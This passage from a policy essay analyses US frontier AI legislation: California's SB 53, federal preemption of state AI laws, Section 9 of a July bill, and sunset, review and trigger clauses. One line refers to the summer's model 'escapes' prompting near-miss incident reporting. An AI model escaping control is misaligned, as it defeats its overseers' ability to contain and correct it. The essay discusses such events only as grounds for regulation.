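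California doesn't fit that prediction so far, because the governor who signed SB 53 called for much more about a year later. Congress might fit it better. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a mistake quickly, while updating a federal law can take years even when most people agree on the change. For example, Congress passed the main chemical safety law in 1976 and did not overhaul it until 2016. ARI therefore wants agencies to have the power to set binding standards from the start.

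Opponents of regulation have the opposite worry, that reporting is a first step towards licensing. Their prediction has held up fairly well. In July 2025 Anthropic described its proposal as "lightweight and flexible", and 11 months later its chief executive wanted the government to have the power to block releases. California moved from summaries to proposed shutdown orders in about the same time. The White House evidently takes the worry seriously, because Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing even though its scheme is voluntary.

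Supporters who defend modest disclosure rules as a foundation for stronger ones can't dismiss the slippery-slope objection as a fallacy, because they are promising a path to stronger rules. They can answer that each step needs its own evidence and vote. Securities law also shows that a reporting system can last for generations without becoming a licensing system. Opponents who think the risks are exaggerated should welcome good reports, since these would be the best way to prove it. The objection is stronger when an agency can add requirements by itself, but a statutory limit on that power is better protection than having no reports.

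### Whether states may go further

The record so far suggests that states are more likely than Congress to pass stronger rules. Whether modest federal rules lead to stronger ones therefore depends largely on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. States can go further if federal law sets only a minimum, but not if it sets a ceiling.

Congress has been arguing about whether to override state AI laws since 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot cancel a state law alone, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband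 Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That month Senator Marsha Blackburn also called for "one federal rulebook for AI", though her draft included a duty of care for developers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

| Text | What states could not do | For how long | Room for stricter state rules |
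|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce most laws that restrict or regulate AI models and systems | Ten years, then five in a compromise | Almost none |
| June 2026 draft | Keep or enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of a model | Three years | On the use and deployment of AI |
| July bill, Section 9 | Impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports | No end date | On other subjects, perhaps including shutdown powers |
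| Senate draft, September | Override of state AI laws, with no published text | Unknown | Unknown |
| Trahan's November revision | Undercut the federal rules | Text not yet published | Yes, if the state law is more protective |

The industry's main argument is the cost of complying with many different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers every kind of AI law, from hiring tools to chatbots. Only three states have laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, and those laws are so similar that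 a company can reuse most of its paperwork.

The sponsors of the June draft have a better argument. They stressed the need for uniformity, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Trahan's office added that transparency and auditing standards "belong and can be better implemented at the federal level", with state attorneys general helping to enforce them. The federal government is better placed than the states to judge evidence about biological weapons. Preemption may also be necessary to pass any bill, because it gives companies and many Republicans a reason to accept audits. Even so, it may not be enough to satisfy them. NetChoice, another industry group, supported the June draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

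Critics answer that Congress would remove more protection than it adds. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" that turns the floor into a ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". That is a sensible test, because the effect of preemption depends on what comes with it. A ceiling set at the level of SB 53 would stop the states from acting just as they are finding its gaps. Safety would suffer much less if the ceiling came with a duty of care and a power to block releases, as in the Senate draft.

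The word "new" in Section 9 of the July bill is unclear, and the three states whose laws the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names as targets could argue that obligations already in force are not new. Section 9 also bars states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whatever the model's size, although the bill itself requires reports only from frontier developers. If thieves stole a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations from a small company, neither the states nor the federal government could require a report under an AI-specific law.

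The third problem affects California's plans. Section 9 covers transparency, outside verification and incident reports, but does not mention safety standards or shutdown orders. On a literal reading, California could keep a power to shut down a dangerous model but could not require the tests and reports it would use to decide when to do so. Companies would probably argue that a state shutdown power conflicts with the federal one, and a court might agree.

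Trahan's summary of 19 November turned Section 9 into a floor. It came 16 days after an election that gave Democrats the House, and after ARI had advertised against preemption in her home state. The election and the advertising explain the change better than anything in a company's report. The same revision extends incident reporting to near misses, a change more likely prompted by the summer's escapes.

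### Clauses that build in a second step

Congress can write the next step into a modest law, through an expiry date, a scheduled review or a trigger, rather than rely on a future majority to revisit it.

An expiry date has helped bring about a stronger law before. The cigarette law of 1965 also stopped the Federal Trade Commission from requiring warnings in advertisements, but only until 1 July 1969. As that date approached, federal agencies proposed strict new rules on advertising. This put pressure on the industry to get a new law, which the permanent parts of the 1965 law had not done. Congress passed one that banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio from January 1971.

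The June draft would have ended both its ban on state laws and the authority of CAISI, which was to receive the incident reports, after three years. The states would have recovered their powers just as the federal system lost its main office. It would be better to let the ban expire and keep the reporting duties. Companies that want a single national rulebook would then have to return to Congress and offer something in exchange for renewing the ban.

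Scheduled reviews are easier to pass but weaker. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general update parts of the law by regulation. In the final version, a state department instead sends recommendations to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The June draft similarly required yearly advice on key definitions, starting by January 2028. Legislators can ignore advice, so a review is much stronger if the official who conducts it can also change the rule. The July bill lets the new Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them.

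A trigger makes a stricter rule apply automatically when a specified event occurs. In 1984 Congress ordered the EPA to set treatment standards that hazardous waste had to meet before companies could bury it, and banned burial outright for any waste whose standard was late. This gave industry a reason to want the standards on time, and the EPA issued the last group by its May 1990 deadline. The FRONTIER Act could use the same device for its minimum requirements on safety frameworks. If the Under Secretary missed the 180-day deadline for issuing them, a default in the statute would require each company to define every threshold by a task and a success rate.

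Congress could also tie a trigger to evidence. If an IVO reported the same serious weakness in two assessments in a row, the Under Secretary would gain the power to order a correction, an intermediate step between a bad report and an emergency order. The trigger should not depend on what a company reports about itself. If a third incident report would bring stricter rules, for example, a developer would have a strong reason not to classify a third event as an incident.
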